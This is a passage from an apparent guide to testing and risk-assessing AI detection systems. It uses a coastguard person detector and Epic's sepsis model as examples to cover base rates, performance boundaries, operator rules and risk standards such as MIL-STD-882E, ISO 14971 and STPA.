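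The table also shows why a hospital cannot simply combine its own base rate with another hospital's figures. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, so the formula, using Michigan's figures, would give a smaller share of correct alerts at MetroHealth. The share was larger because MetroHealth's false-alarm rate was a quarter of Michigan's. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict in patients who arrive with it than in patients with complicated conditions who develop it in hospital.

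Age has a similar effect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version, without retraining, on 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%). Yet alerts were correct less often for the older group (13.7% against 22.9%), because the model raised false alarms on 32% of older patients without sepsis and on under 1% of younger ones.

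Their figures can be reweighted for a hypothetical hospital where 60% of patients are over 69, 30% are between 34 and 69, and 10% are younger. Sepsis would occur in about 5% of its stays, compared with 3.3% at Tufts. Someone who changed only the base rate in the formula would expect 21% of flagged patients to have sepsis. Reweighting the rates for each age group gives 14%, with about a quarter of all patients flagged.

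Evaluations of the first version of Epic's sepsis model still hurt its reputation. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model's average area under the curve was 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models. That objection is fair, since Wong and colleagues measured between 0.82 and 0.92 for the second version. Some hospitals still run the first version, so a hospital needs to know which one it has.

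### Checks before relying on a figure

The sepsis evaluations contain several figures that are correct but can still mislead an operator. Buyers can find most of them by asking the developer for the raw counts and the counting rules.

The first step is to use the counts to find the share of test cases that contained a target. Eisenberg, a physician, warns that published predictive values tend to come from groups in which the disease is more common than in ordinary practice, and wants authors to standardise them. Until they do, readers can recalculate the values for their own base rate.

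Exclusions need the same attention. The second Epic model cannot score patients reliably in their first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all patients with sepsis. The coastguard would face the same problem if a developer discarded blurred images before testing.

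Buyers should also ask when an alarm counts as correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied the model's first version in two Houston emergency departments. It found that 7.6% of alerts were correct if sepsis had to begin within six hours of the alert, and 31.4% if sepsis at any point in the hospital stay counted. But in half of the cases with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

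The share of alerts counted as correct can roughly double depending on how the target is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. They found that 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis by the definition Epic had used to train the model, 6.8% by the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting, and 5.9% by the definition used for public health surveillance. Similarly, a person detector would score higher if the test counted an empty life jacket as a person.

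The rate also depends on what the developer counted. At Tufts, 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, but when Tuttle and colleagues assessed the model's predictions hour by hour, only about 4% of positive predictions were followed by sepsis within eight hours. Staff respond to alerts as they appear, so the second figure is closer to their experience. For video at 30 frames a second, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame produces 108 falsely flagged frames an hour. The unit counted also affects the margin of error, which is why Dutta and colleagues allowed for patients who came to hospital more than once when they calculated theirs.

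Test results from another site or an earlier version of a system are a less reliable guide to the performance operators will see. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, by Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, found that the area under the curve fell by 0.037 on average when researchers tested such systems on outside data, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies. Thresholds also transfer poorly between sites. The score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. The Department of Defense guidebook says that developers change AI systems so quickly that testers struggle to apply old results to the current version.

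The easiest check is to count alarms, which doesn't require knowing where anyone is. From the converted figures, the operator should expect 5 or 6 alarms an hour, or about 54 in ten hours of searching. Chance alone would rarely push that count above 70, although a patch of whitecaps can set off several alarms together. If the operator gets 150, the false-alarm rate, the mixture of conditions or the threshold differs from the one in the calculation, and the station should stop using the 8% figure until it knows which. A normal count is weaker evidence that the figures are right, because so few alarms are real that a detector could miss every person in the water and still produce about 50.

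## Finding the conditions in which the system fails

Operators need to know at the start of a shift which conditions the detector can handle. If the alarm count is three times higher than expected, they can infer that something has changed, but they won't know what, and the search may be half over by then. The limit of the conditions in which the detector works well enough for the task is its performance boundary. An average can't show where that boundary lies, because a detector that finds 90% of people overall may still find hardly anyone in a rough sea at night.

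### Why it is harder than finding a stall speed

Pilots have long worked with a performance boundary called the stall speed, below which an aircraft's wings no longer hold it up. The stall speed rises with the square root of the weight, so an aircraft that is 21% heavier stalls at a speed 10% higher. Because of this rule, test pilots don't have to measure the stall speed for every load, and the manufacturer can print the results in a handbook.

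No such formula exists for a detector that learned from examples. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that learned components may have no underlying physics from which testers could predict the output. It lists dozens of conditions that vary, from sun angle to passing wildlife, and estimates that they could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways. Performance can also drop suddenly because some models are sensitive to small changes in their input, as the department notes in its guidebook on AI. And nobody may have thought to record some of the causes, such as salt drying on the lens.

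Conditions that are harmless separately can also cause a failure together. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. It degraded the picture, garbled the question, and then combined the two kinds of damage in 400 ways. One model correctly answered "black" when the picture was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained a few wrong characters, but it answered "brown" when both changes were made.

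Of the questions that the two Qwen models got right under all 40 single changes, they got 26% to 29% wrong under at least one combination. Yet they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions, so an average would barely have shown the problem. The models were small, and larger ones may do better, but the failures were mostly not random, since about 90% recurred when Wan and Wang reran them.

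### Splitting the results by condition

The cheapest way to look for the boundary is to sort existing test results by condition. Suppose the developer of the person detector had recorded the sea state as well as the time of day. The 100 sectors with a person might then divide like this:

| Condition | People | Found | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, calm | 60 | 58 | 97% | 88% to 100% |
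| Day, rough | 20 | 18 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| Night, calm | 15 | 12 | 80% | 52% to 96% |
| Night, rough | 5 | 2 | 40% | 5% to 85% |

The bottom row looks alarming, but it describes five people. On this evidence the detector could be almost useless on rough nights or nearly as good as its average. More trials would narrow the range, assuming the detector went on finding 40%:

| People tested on rough nights | 95% confidence interval |
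|---|---|
| 5 | 5% to 85% |
| 25 | 21% to 61% |
| 100 | 30% to 50% |
| 400 | 35% to 45% |

The developer could have had 25 dummies in each cell by dividing the same 100 evenly. About 100 in each cell, or 400 in all, is a sensible target, since halving the interval again would take four times as many. To have an 80% chance of telling a cell with 90% sensitivity from one with 70%, testers need about 60 dummies in each. Telling 90% from 80% takes about 200 in each. Testers should also spread the dummies for rough nights over several different nights, because those on any one night share the same moon and waves.

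Each additional two-way split doubles the number of cells. Six splits make 64 cells, which require 6,400 dummies at 100 per cell. Testers who check many cells will also find some that look bad only by chance. If a detector works equally well in 20 conditions, about one of them will still look significantly different at the usual 5% level.

Sorting also can't reveal a cause that nobody recorded. If the detector misses people in dark clothing and nobody recorded what they wore, those misses will be scattered across all four rows.

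### Varying several conditions together

Sorted results cover only the weather the developer happened to have. In a designed experiment, testers choose the combinations of conditions in advance. If they start from a calm day and change one condition at a time, they cannot detect interactions, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns. If the sensitivities in the table are right, darkness alone lowers sensitivity by 17 percentage points and a rough sea alone lowers it by 7. A tester who never combined them might expect 73% on a rough night, when the true figure would be 40%.

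A full factorial experiment covers every combination of conditions and uses each trial in more than one comparison. With 100 dummies in each of the four cells, testers can compare 200 by night with 200 by day, then use the same 400 to compare rough seas with calm. Varying one condition at a time, with 200 dummies on each side of each comparison, would take 600.

When there are too many combinations to test, a fractional factorial experiment covers a structured selection, perhaps 16 of the 64. Testers have to assume that the more complicated interactions are small, because the selection can't separate them all. Wan and Wang measured how much a reduced test can miss. A set of 25 combinations that included every pair of settings exposed only 53% to 57% of the Qwen questions with a hidden failure. Starting with the most severe combinations exposed 65% to 68%, and starting with those in which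 other models had most often failed exposed about 80%. The coastguard would therefore do well to start with conditions in which an earlier version or a rival detector failed.

Live trials are slow because testers have to wait for conditions such as a rough sea on a moonless night. The Department of Defense recommends running many cheap tests first, then saving the expensive, realistic ones for conditions where the outcome is in doubt. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) cautions that controlled tests may not capture the complications of real operations. Some live trials should therefore repeat conditions that seemed safe in simulation.

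### Searching for failures nobody expected

Designed experiments vary only the conditions testers thought of. Software can look for other patterns by grouping similar images and picking out the groups where the system makes many errors. A person then looks at each of these groups and tries to identify what its images have in common.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people draw the right conclusions from such groups. Fifteen computing students looked at sets of 20 images and wrote down where they thought an object detection model did badly. The researchers checked 136 of these guesses on other images, and counted a guess as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on images that matched it. Guesses were correct 73% of the time for sets chosen by a program called Domino, 49% for sets chosen by a second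 program, PlaneSpot, and 35% for sets chosen at random from the model's errors. Only Domino was clearly better than the random selection.

Even when at least 15 of the 20 images in a group fitted the student's description, only 60% of guesses were right, about the same as for the two programs overall. The three students who saw the same group agreed on an explanation only a quarter of the time. The programs pick out only errors, so a group might show 20 missed swimmers beside orange lifeboats when the detector had found hundreds of others beside identical boats. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats these groups as a source of hypotheses, which testers should check on all the images that fit the description.

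The method also needs many errors to group, and the developer's test produced only ten misses. A swimmer may fill only a few pixels of a frame, so software that compares whole frames may group the misses by how the sea looks. *GH-ESD* (2025) presents a search method that works on individual objects, and notes that most existing benchmarks for such searches use labels for whole images.

Testers can also test the system near the limits of the conditions its developers intend it for (its operational design domain). The Department of Defense describes software that searches a simulation for places where results change quickly. Suppose the detector finds 92% of simulated people in one-metre waves and 55% in two-metre waves. The software would try 1.5 metres next and keep narrowing the range until it found the height at which detection drops. The coastguard would then put dummies in the water in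 waves of about that height. This can find a sudden drop that a simple split into calm and rough would hide. But if the simulated spray looks nothing like real spray, the software will give a precise but wrong height for the drop.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes generating test cases from a probability model of the system's intended operating conditions, so that testers can apply statistics to the results. So far, the method has been used in exploratory work on object detection for railways.

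Milder tests are still needed because they can reveal failures that severe ones miss. Of the questions that Qwen passed under each change alone and under all 25 combinations at maximum strength, it failed 11% to 14% under some other combination. This may be partly because Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so mild garbling could damage a word that strong garbling had left intact. Similarly, moderate waves at sea may produce glare that a storm does not.

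### Detecting unfamiliar inputs during use

Even thorough tests may not cover everything that comes up during a search. A run-time monitor is software that checks each input while the system is running. One common type compares the input with the training data and warns if it looks unfamiliar. For example, it might flag a frame full of sleet if the detector was trained on images taken in clear weather.

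A system can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one. The detector might find a person beside a strangely painted hull, yet miss a swimmer in an ordinary grey sea. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found that very good scores for spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. They propose judging a monitor by whether it discards wrong outputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard and notes that even the training data usually contains cases the model gets wrong.

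A monitor judged this way has its own sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and its results also depend on the base rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 sectors, the system was silent on 9,457, and 5 of those held a person. A monitor that flagged 60% of those misses and 5% of the correct silences would send the operator to about 476 sectors to find 3 people. At two minutes each, that adds nearly ten minutes of checking to every hour, about as much as the alarms already take. This station has time for that, but a busier one might not. Monitors also use computing power, and the Department of Defense describes it as a significant challenge to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time.

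### Errors that people can learn to predict

Finding the conditions in which a system fails helps operators only if they can remember and recognise them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied which patterns of error people can learn. They hired 25 workers online for each version of a game and discarded the results of the lowest-scoring quarter.

In the game, objects came down an assembly line and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. Players who accepted Marvin's verdict gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, so accepting made money on average only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. They could instead press a button that worked out the answer, and neither gain nor lose money. Players had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could earn well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

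Players scored higher when one simple rule, such as "red and square", described all of Marvin's errors than when it took two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Scores were generally lower when the objects had more visible features. Even a simple rule could take time to learn. One player's Marvin always erred on small circles. The player learned to distrust it on small red circles, but then wrongly trusted it on small blue ones. The player made most of their mistakes in the first 45 rounds.

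The researchers also made the rule a less reliable guide to Marvin's errors. When Marvin erred on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and none of the others, players still improved with practice. But when it erred on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of the others, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that it can be worth giving up a little accuracy for errors that are easier to predict. Suppose the coastguard can choose between two detectors, and 1,000 people will need finding over the years, 100 of them on rough nights. Detector A finds 92% of people in all conditions, and its misses follow no pattern. Detector B finds only 18% on rough nights but 98% the rest of the time. Used alone, A finds 920 people and B finds 900. But B's operators know to search by eye on rough nights. If they find 70 of the 100 people on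 those nights, the total with B rises to 952.

This depends on how well people can do the job without the machine. If operators searching dark, choppy water by eye would find fewer than 38 of those 100 people, A is the better choice. The game left this out because its button always gave the right answer. It also showed players the result of every round, whereas a search operator may never learn of a miss. When Marvin erred on 15% of the objects outside the rule, accepting its verdict on them earned an average of only 1 cent instead of 4, so players who hesitated lost little.

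There is little other evidence. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research compared different patterns of AI error. One recent experiment suggests that a pattern of errors need not match people's sense of what is difficult. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task worth 50 cents.

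The average bid fell from 27 cents to 24 and then 21 as failures increased. It did not differ significantly between failures on easy diagrams (23 cents) and failures on hard ones (25 cents). The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more, and suggest that both patterns were about equally easy to notice. Bids measure how willing people were to use the tool, but not whether they would use it on the right tasks.

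Operators' knowledge of when to trust the system can become outdated after an update. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that a more accurate version can worsen the team's performance if the new version makes mistakes in cases where users had learned to trust the old one.

### Turning the results into rules

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. To turn such descriptions into rules, the station must first decide what performance is good enough. Suppose operators may leave silent sectors alone only where the detector finds at least 70% of people. The station tests 100 dummies in each of the four conditions and gets the same sensitivities as before. To be careful, it applies the 70% limit to the bottom of each confidence interval:

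| Condition | Sensitivity | Bottom of the interval | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, calm | 97% | 91% | Use the detector |
| Day, rough | 90% | 82% | Use the detector |
| Night, calm | 80% | 71% | Use the detector |
| Night, rough | 40% | 30% | Search by eye |

The operator needs to remember only "not at night in rough sea". The shorter rule "not at night" would also prevent use of the detector on calm nights, when it is good enough. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a similar choice for a self-driving car that might hit a vehicle intruding from the next lane. The car's speed accounts for most of the risk, but a lower general speed limit would make the system unavailable too often. The solution is to limit how much faster the car may go than the traffic beside it.

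A rule should refer to things the operator can see. "Wave height above 1.25 metres" is little use to someone without a wave buoy, but "whitecaps across most of the picture" is easy to check. "Night" could mean sunset to sunrise. Untested conditions, such as fog, should be treated as bad until somebody tests them. Rare failures that depend on an odd combination of details should stay in the overall error rate, because operators couldn't memorise them all.

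The station should then test operators' boundary awareness by checking whether they can apply the rules. Anthis and colleagues had participants predict whether the tool would succeed at each task before they saw the result, and paid 10 cents for each correct prediction. The coastguard could show operators 40 recorded scenes without the detector's output and ask whether they would use the detector or search by eye. Half the scenes should fall on each side of the boundary, so that an operator who always gives the same answer scores only 50%. Many should be close to the boundary, such as scenes at dusk or in a moderate chop.

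Trainers should count separately how often operators would use the detector where it fails and how often they would refuse it where it works. If operators disagree about whether to use the detector in the same dusk scene, the rule probably needs clearer wording, and the station should test the revised rule on new scenes. Comparing these operators with a second group given only the detector's average sensitivity would show whether the rules improve operators' choices.

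## Determining risk in a particular context of use

A rule such as "not at night in rough sea" depends on what share of people the station requires the detector to find. So far the station has used 70%, which it chose arbitrarily. To choose a threshold with better justification, it has to estimate risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A detector error doesn't always lead to harm, because the operator may still spot a missed swimmer on the video a minute later.

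The risk of using software depends on what it is used for. If a surf club used the same detector to count bathers for its annual report, the detector could miss one in ten without anyone being hurt.

### Tracing an error to a harm

A risk estimate takes six steps:

1. Describe the context of use.
2. List the ways harm could arise, including those in which everything works as designed.
3. Trace each one from the situation, through the system's error and the operator's response, to the harm.
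4. Estimate each link.
5. Rank the results.
6. Decide which risks are tolerable, and who has the authority to say so.

In the coastguard context, one operator ashore searches cold water with a drone, a video feed, the detector's flags and a single helicopter. One sector in 200 holds a person, so 10,000 sectors hold 50 people, and the detector misses 5 of them.

What happens to those 5 depends on the operator. Suppose that an operator who keeps watching the video finds 40% of the people the detector missed, and that one who relies on its silence finds 10%. The rest are lost:

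people lost = people in the water × share the detector misses × share of those the operator also misses

| Conditions | People the detector misses | Lost if the operator keeps watching | Lost if the operator relies on silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the developer's test | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Night | 15 | 9 | 13.5 |

(Half a person is an average over many searches.) The software is the same in all four cases, but the largest loss is four and a half times the smallest. The operator's behaviour matters as much as a substantial improvement in the detector. If the developer raised night sensitivity from 70% to 80%, the detector would miss 10 people, and an operator who relied on its silence would lose 9 of them. A watchful operator using the old version would also lose 9.

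Improving the detector can also backfire. Suppose an update raises average sensitivity from 90% to 92%, and operators are so pleased that they stop watching the video. The detector now misses 4 people instead of 5, but the operators lose 3.6 instead of 3.

The operator's 40% has to be measured on people the detector missed. Someone who spots 80% of all swimmers on video might spot only 40% of the ones the detector missed, because spray and dark clothing hide people from both the detector and the operator. Using the 80% figure would predict one person lost instead of three. Even 40% is probably too high at night. If it falls to 20%, the watchful operator loses 12 people.

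People can also come to harm after the detector correctly flags them. Suppose exercises suggest that in average conditions the operator mistakes 2 of the 45 correctly flagged people for debris, and that crews fail to find 1 of the other 43 because the picture was old. With a watchful operator, the station then loses 3 people to the detector's misses, 2 to dismissed flags and 1 to old pictures. The station can use this ranking to decide where to look first, though a cheap remedy for old pictures might still be worth putting before an expensive one for misses.

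Whether 6 losses in 50 are tolerable depends partly on the alternative. If a crew searching by eye in the same time would lose 10 people, the station is better off with the detector, even if its operator relies on the absence of alerts and losses rise to 7.5. The station should still ask whether it could save more people at a reasonable cost. There is no formula for what is reasonable, so someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk has to decide.

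### What medical and general AI standards add

ISO 14971 (2019), the international standard for medical device risk management, describes a similar chain but splits the probability of harm in two. It separates the probability that someone ends up in a hazardous situation, such as floating in a sector that nobody will look at again, from the probability that this situation injures or kills them. With a watchful operator, the detector's misses leave 3 people in 50, or 6%, in the hazardous situation. If four in five of them die in cold water, the overall probability of death is 4.8%. In a warm bay full of yachts, where perhaps one in ten would die, it is 0.6%, even though the detector and the operator perform the same.

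The standard also requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. An obvious example is relying on the absence of alerts, which will tempt an operator with hundreds of sectors to clear before dark. A developer who writes "keep watching the video" in the manual therefore can't base the risk estimate only on operators who follow that instruction. Manufacturers must also check whether a safety measure creates new risks, and evaluate the risk that remains after all the measures are in place. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Where nobody can estimate the probability of harm, they list the possible consequences and use those to assess the risk.

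The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 for voluntary use, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In the map function, an organisation records the system's purpose and setting, its users, the limits of its knowledge, how people will oversee it and whom it could affect. The organisation should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

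Mapping helps a station identify more of the people who could be harmed. A station thinking only about the sinking might forget the crew of a yacht in trouble 20 miles up the coast, who have to wait while the only helicopter investigates a floating crate. But the framework does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. A careful description of the setting would not by itself reveal that the night search loses three times as many people, so the station still has to estimate the links.

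### Risk matrices and Cox's criticism

Many organisations rank hazards on a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side and probability along the other. The US military's version is in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists an amended version from September 2023 as current.

In the 2012 text, "Catastrophic" covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers losses from $1 million up to $10 million, "Marginal" from $100,000 up to $1 million, and "Negligible" anything smaller, each with matching levels of injury and environmental damage. The probability levels run from "Frequent", for something likely to happen often in the life of an item, to "Improbable". The grid turns each pair into a level of risk:

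| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A separate level, "Eliminated", applies only when the hazard no longer exists, so training and warnings do not qualify a hazard for it. Before people are exposed to a known hazard, an official with the right authority must accept the risk. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the people who will operate the system must also formally agree beforehand.

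On this matrix, all four of the coastguard's cases are Catastrophic, Frequent and High, because each involves repeated deaths. A station using the matrix could not tell that it loses 3 people in one case and 13.5 in another.

Louis Anthony Cox described this and worse problems in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox found that when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common, matrices can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than picking at random.

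A two-by-two grid of probability and severity can rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose each scale runs from 0 to 1, with the dividing lines at 0.5, and the probability and severity of each hazard in a group add up to 0.75. A hazard with 0.375 for both falls in the low cell, and its risk, probability times severity, is about 0.14. A hazard with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 falls in a medium cell, but its risk is only 0.065. In this group, every hazard in the low cell carries more risk than every hazard in the medium cells, so anyone who dealt with the medium ones first would be addressing the smaller risks first.

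The military grid can produce similar reversals. In the standard's example figures, "Remote" covers probabilities from one in a million up to one in a thousand, and "Occasional" from there up to one in a hundred. A two-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million is therefore rated Serious, although the expected loss is $20. A 0.9% chance of losing $900,000 is rated only Medium, although the expected loss is $8,100, about 400 times as much. An official may reasonably give a disaster more weight than its expected loss, but few would knowingly choose a factor of 400.

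Some researchers agreed with Cox about the problem and proposed repairs to the grid. Levine (2012) proposed logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies probability or severity by the same factor. Hazards of equal risk then lie along straight diagonals, which the coloured cells can follow much more closely. Duijm (2015) suggested plotting hazards on continuous scales, which avoids jumps at the edges of cells. The military grid is already partly logarithmic, since each severity band starts at ten times the loss of the one below, but its "Remote" probability band spans a factor of a thousand.

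Other defenders argue that people use matrices when they have no good numbers, and that a rough ranking everyone can discuss is better than invented decimals. Cox advised caution and a clear explanation of the judgements behind each rating, but did not call for a ban. A matrix seems reasonable for sorting thirty hazards at a first meeting, but once the station has counted misses in an exercise, it should rank by those counts. Under the Department of Defense standard, too, representative data on how often a hazard occurs are generally preferable to verbal descriptions.

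### How much depends on the software

MIL-STD-882E treats software differently, because its authors considered the probability that a software function will fail too hard to estimate from past data. Developers instead combine the severity of a possible accident with the amount of control the software has. The result decides how thoroughly they must examine it. If someone could die, the requirements are:

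| Category | What the software does | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Acts with no opportunity for anyone to detect a problem and step in | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and test safety in depth |
| Semi-autonomous | Acts but leaves time to step in, or shows information on which the operator must act at once | The same |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Needs a person to complete its commands, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups | The same, without the code |
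| Influential | Informs decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | Analyse requirements and architecture, and test safety in depth |
| No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that affects safety | Nothing further |

If the developer skips this work in either of the top two categories, the program must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The manager then has to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk.

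The detector's category depends on how people use it. If the operator watches the video independently and there is another backup, such as a second lookout, the developer could argue for "redundant fault tolerant". If the operator treats the absence of an alert as an all-clear, a miss leads directly to a death, which is closer to "semi-autonomous". Operators can quickly increase the software's influence beyond what designers assumed when they assigned the category by looking away from the video.

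The required analysis fits older software better than a learned detector. According to the Department of Defense guidebook on testing AI, computer-vision models can have hundreds of millions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which generally have no straightforward interpretation. A safety engineer would learn little from the code about why the detector misses dark jackets, but testers can count how often it misses them. Estimated probabilities are therefore more useful for a detector than the standard implies for software in general, provided the test resembles the search.

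*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug makers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines the risk of using a model by two factors. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to a decision compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. The FDA took these ideas from V&V 40, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for physics-based computer models of medical devices.

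The draft gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants may go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In the second, a model checks pictures of vials for the right amount of an injectable drug. The consequence is high because a wrong fill could lead to medication errors, but staff also measure a sample from every batch, which lowers the model's influence and reduces the risk to medium. As risk increases, the FDA expects models to meet stricter performance criteria and may request more evidence.

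A coastguard has a weaker case for the same reduction, even though a person watches the video. Staff measure the sampled vials whatever the model concludes, but an operator tends to look where the detector points. In simulated drone flights by Wickens and colleagues, busy pilots with an aid that missed failures caught fewer of them than pilots with no aid. The station should count the operator as separate evidence only as far as exercises show that the operator finds people the detector missed.

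The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page, which lists publications up to January 2026, still describes the guidance as a draft, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as awaiting completion. There is also no settled method for assessing the risks of medical devices that use generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to do this.

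### Using risk to decide what to test

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoD Manual 5000.101, 2024) requires a mission-based risk assessment that describes the risks to the user and to operations, and quantifies them where possible. Testers use the assessment to help set the scope of testing, and return to it when they decide whether a system is ready for the next trial. They must also evaluate the consequences of potential errors.

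The coastguard can do something similar by checking which uncertain estimate most affects the number of people lost. The night sensitivity of 70% came from only 20 people, with a confidence interval of 46% to 88%. Across that range, the detector would miss 6 to 27 of the 50 people, and a watchful operator would still lose about 4 to 16. Uncertainty about the operator matters less. If the operator finds anywhere from 10% to 40% of the people the detector misses, the number lost at 70% sensitivity ranges from 9 to 13.5. The station should use its next test nights to put more dummies in dark water before refining its estimate of how many missed people the operator finds.

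### When nothing breaks

These calculations all start from an error, but people can also die without any error by the detector, the operator or the helicopter crew. Suppose the drone films an empty sector at noon. The detector correctly reports nothing, and the coordinator follows procedure and marks the sector as searched. At half past twelve, a survivor drifts into it from a second sector that the drone hasn't reached yet. When the drone gets to the second sector, it is empty too, and nobody goes back to the first.

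Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method associated with the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, looks for harms like this. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the operation and what information comes back. They then take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe in four ways, which for launching the helicopter might give:

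| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The operator leaves a real flag waiting behind twenty others |
| Somebody takes it when it does harm | The helicopter goes to debris as a distress call comes in from elsewhere |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The crew leaves after the survivor has drifted out of the flagged sector |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The crew searches only the flagged sector and turns back |

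Finally, analysts work out why each could happen. In the drifting survivor's case, sectors stay marked as "searched" on the coordinator's map even though the current can carry a survivor into them later. A better detector would not help, because the drone doesn't return to those sectors. The station could have the mark expire after a period based on the current, so that the drone searches the sector again.

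According to leaked accounts, the Minab strike involved a gap of this kind, because the system that held an analyst's note about the school was not connected to the main intelligence database.

STPA is qualitative, so it can produce a long list of scenarios without showing which to address first. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis, proposes an alternative to the military risk matrix, using the effectiveness of safety measures in place of probability. This makes sense for new systems with no accident record. But a weak safeguard against something that happens once a decade may matter less than a fairly good one against something that happens every night, so a station should also count how often a situation arises if it can.

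### What the operator needs from the analysis

Operators have little use for a code from a risk matrix. They need to know which errors matter, how bad those errors are and what reduces them. For the detector, the analysis might give them this:

| What goes wrong | How bad it is | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses someone | It misses 5 people in 50 on average and 15 at night, and most of those nobody finds will die in cold water | Watch the video of silent sectors, above all at night |
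| The operator takes a real flag for debris | 2 of 45 real flags | Zoom in before dismissing a flag |
| The picture is old | Crews fail to find 1 of the 43 people they are sent to | Search down-current of the flag |
| A survivor drifts into a searched sector | Not measured | Search the sector again when its mark expires |

All four remedies require the operator to do more. The Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E ranks remedies by how well they generally work, and places procedures and training last. Designers should first try to remove the hazard, then reduce it by changing the design, then add engineered safeguards, and then add warning devices. Where an accident could kill someone, the standard advises against relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

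The station should therefore also look for safeguards that work when the operator is tired. It could fit a better night camera, or have the drone automatically film each sector twice after dark. If misses on the two passes were independent, the second pass would cut the night misses from 15 to 4.5. The real gain would be smaller, because a detector that misses a dark jacket once will often miss it again. The station should measure the gain with dummies before telling anyone to watch less video.

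Until then, the operator's attention matters most at night. Over the same 10,000 sectors, watching the video instead of relying on the absence of an alert saves 1.5 more people in average conditions and 4.5 more at night. A station that can spare a second person to watch for only one shift should assign them to the night shift.

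## Writing the performance sheet and keeping it current

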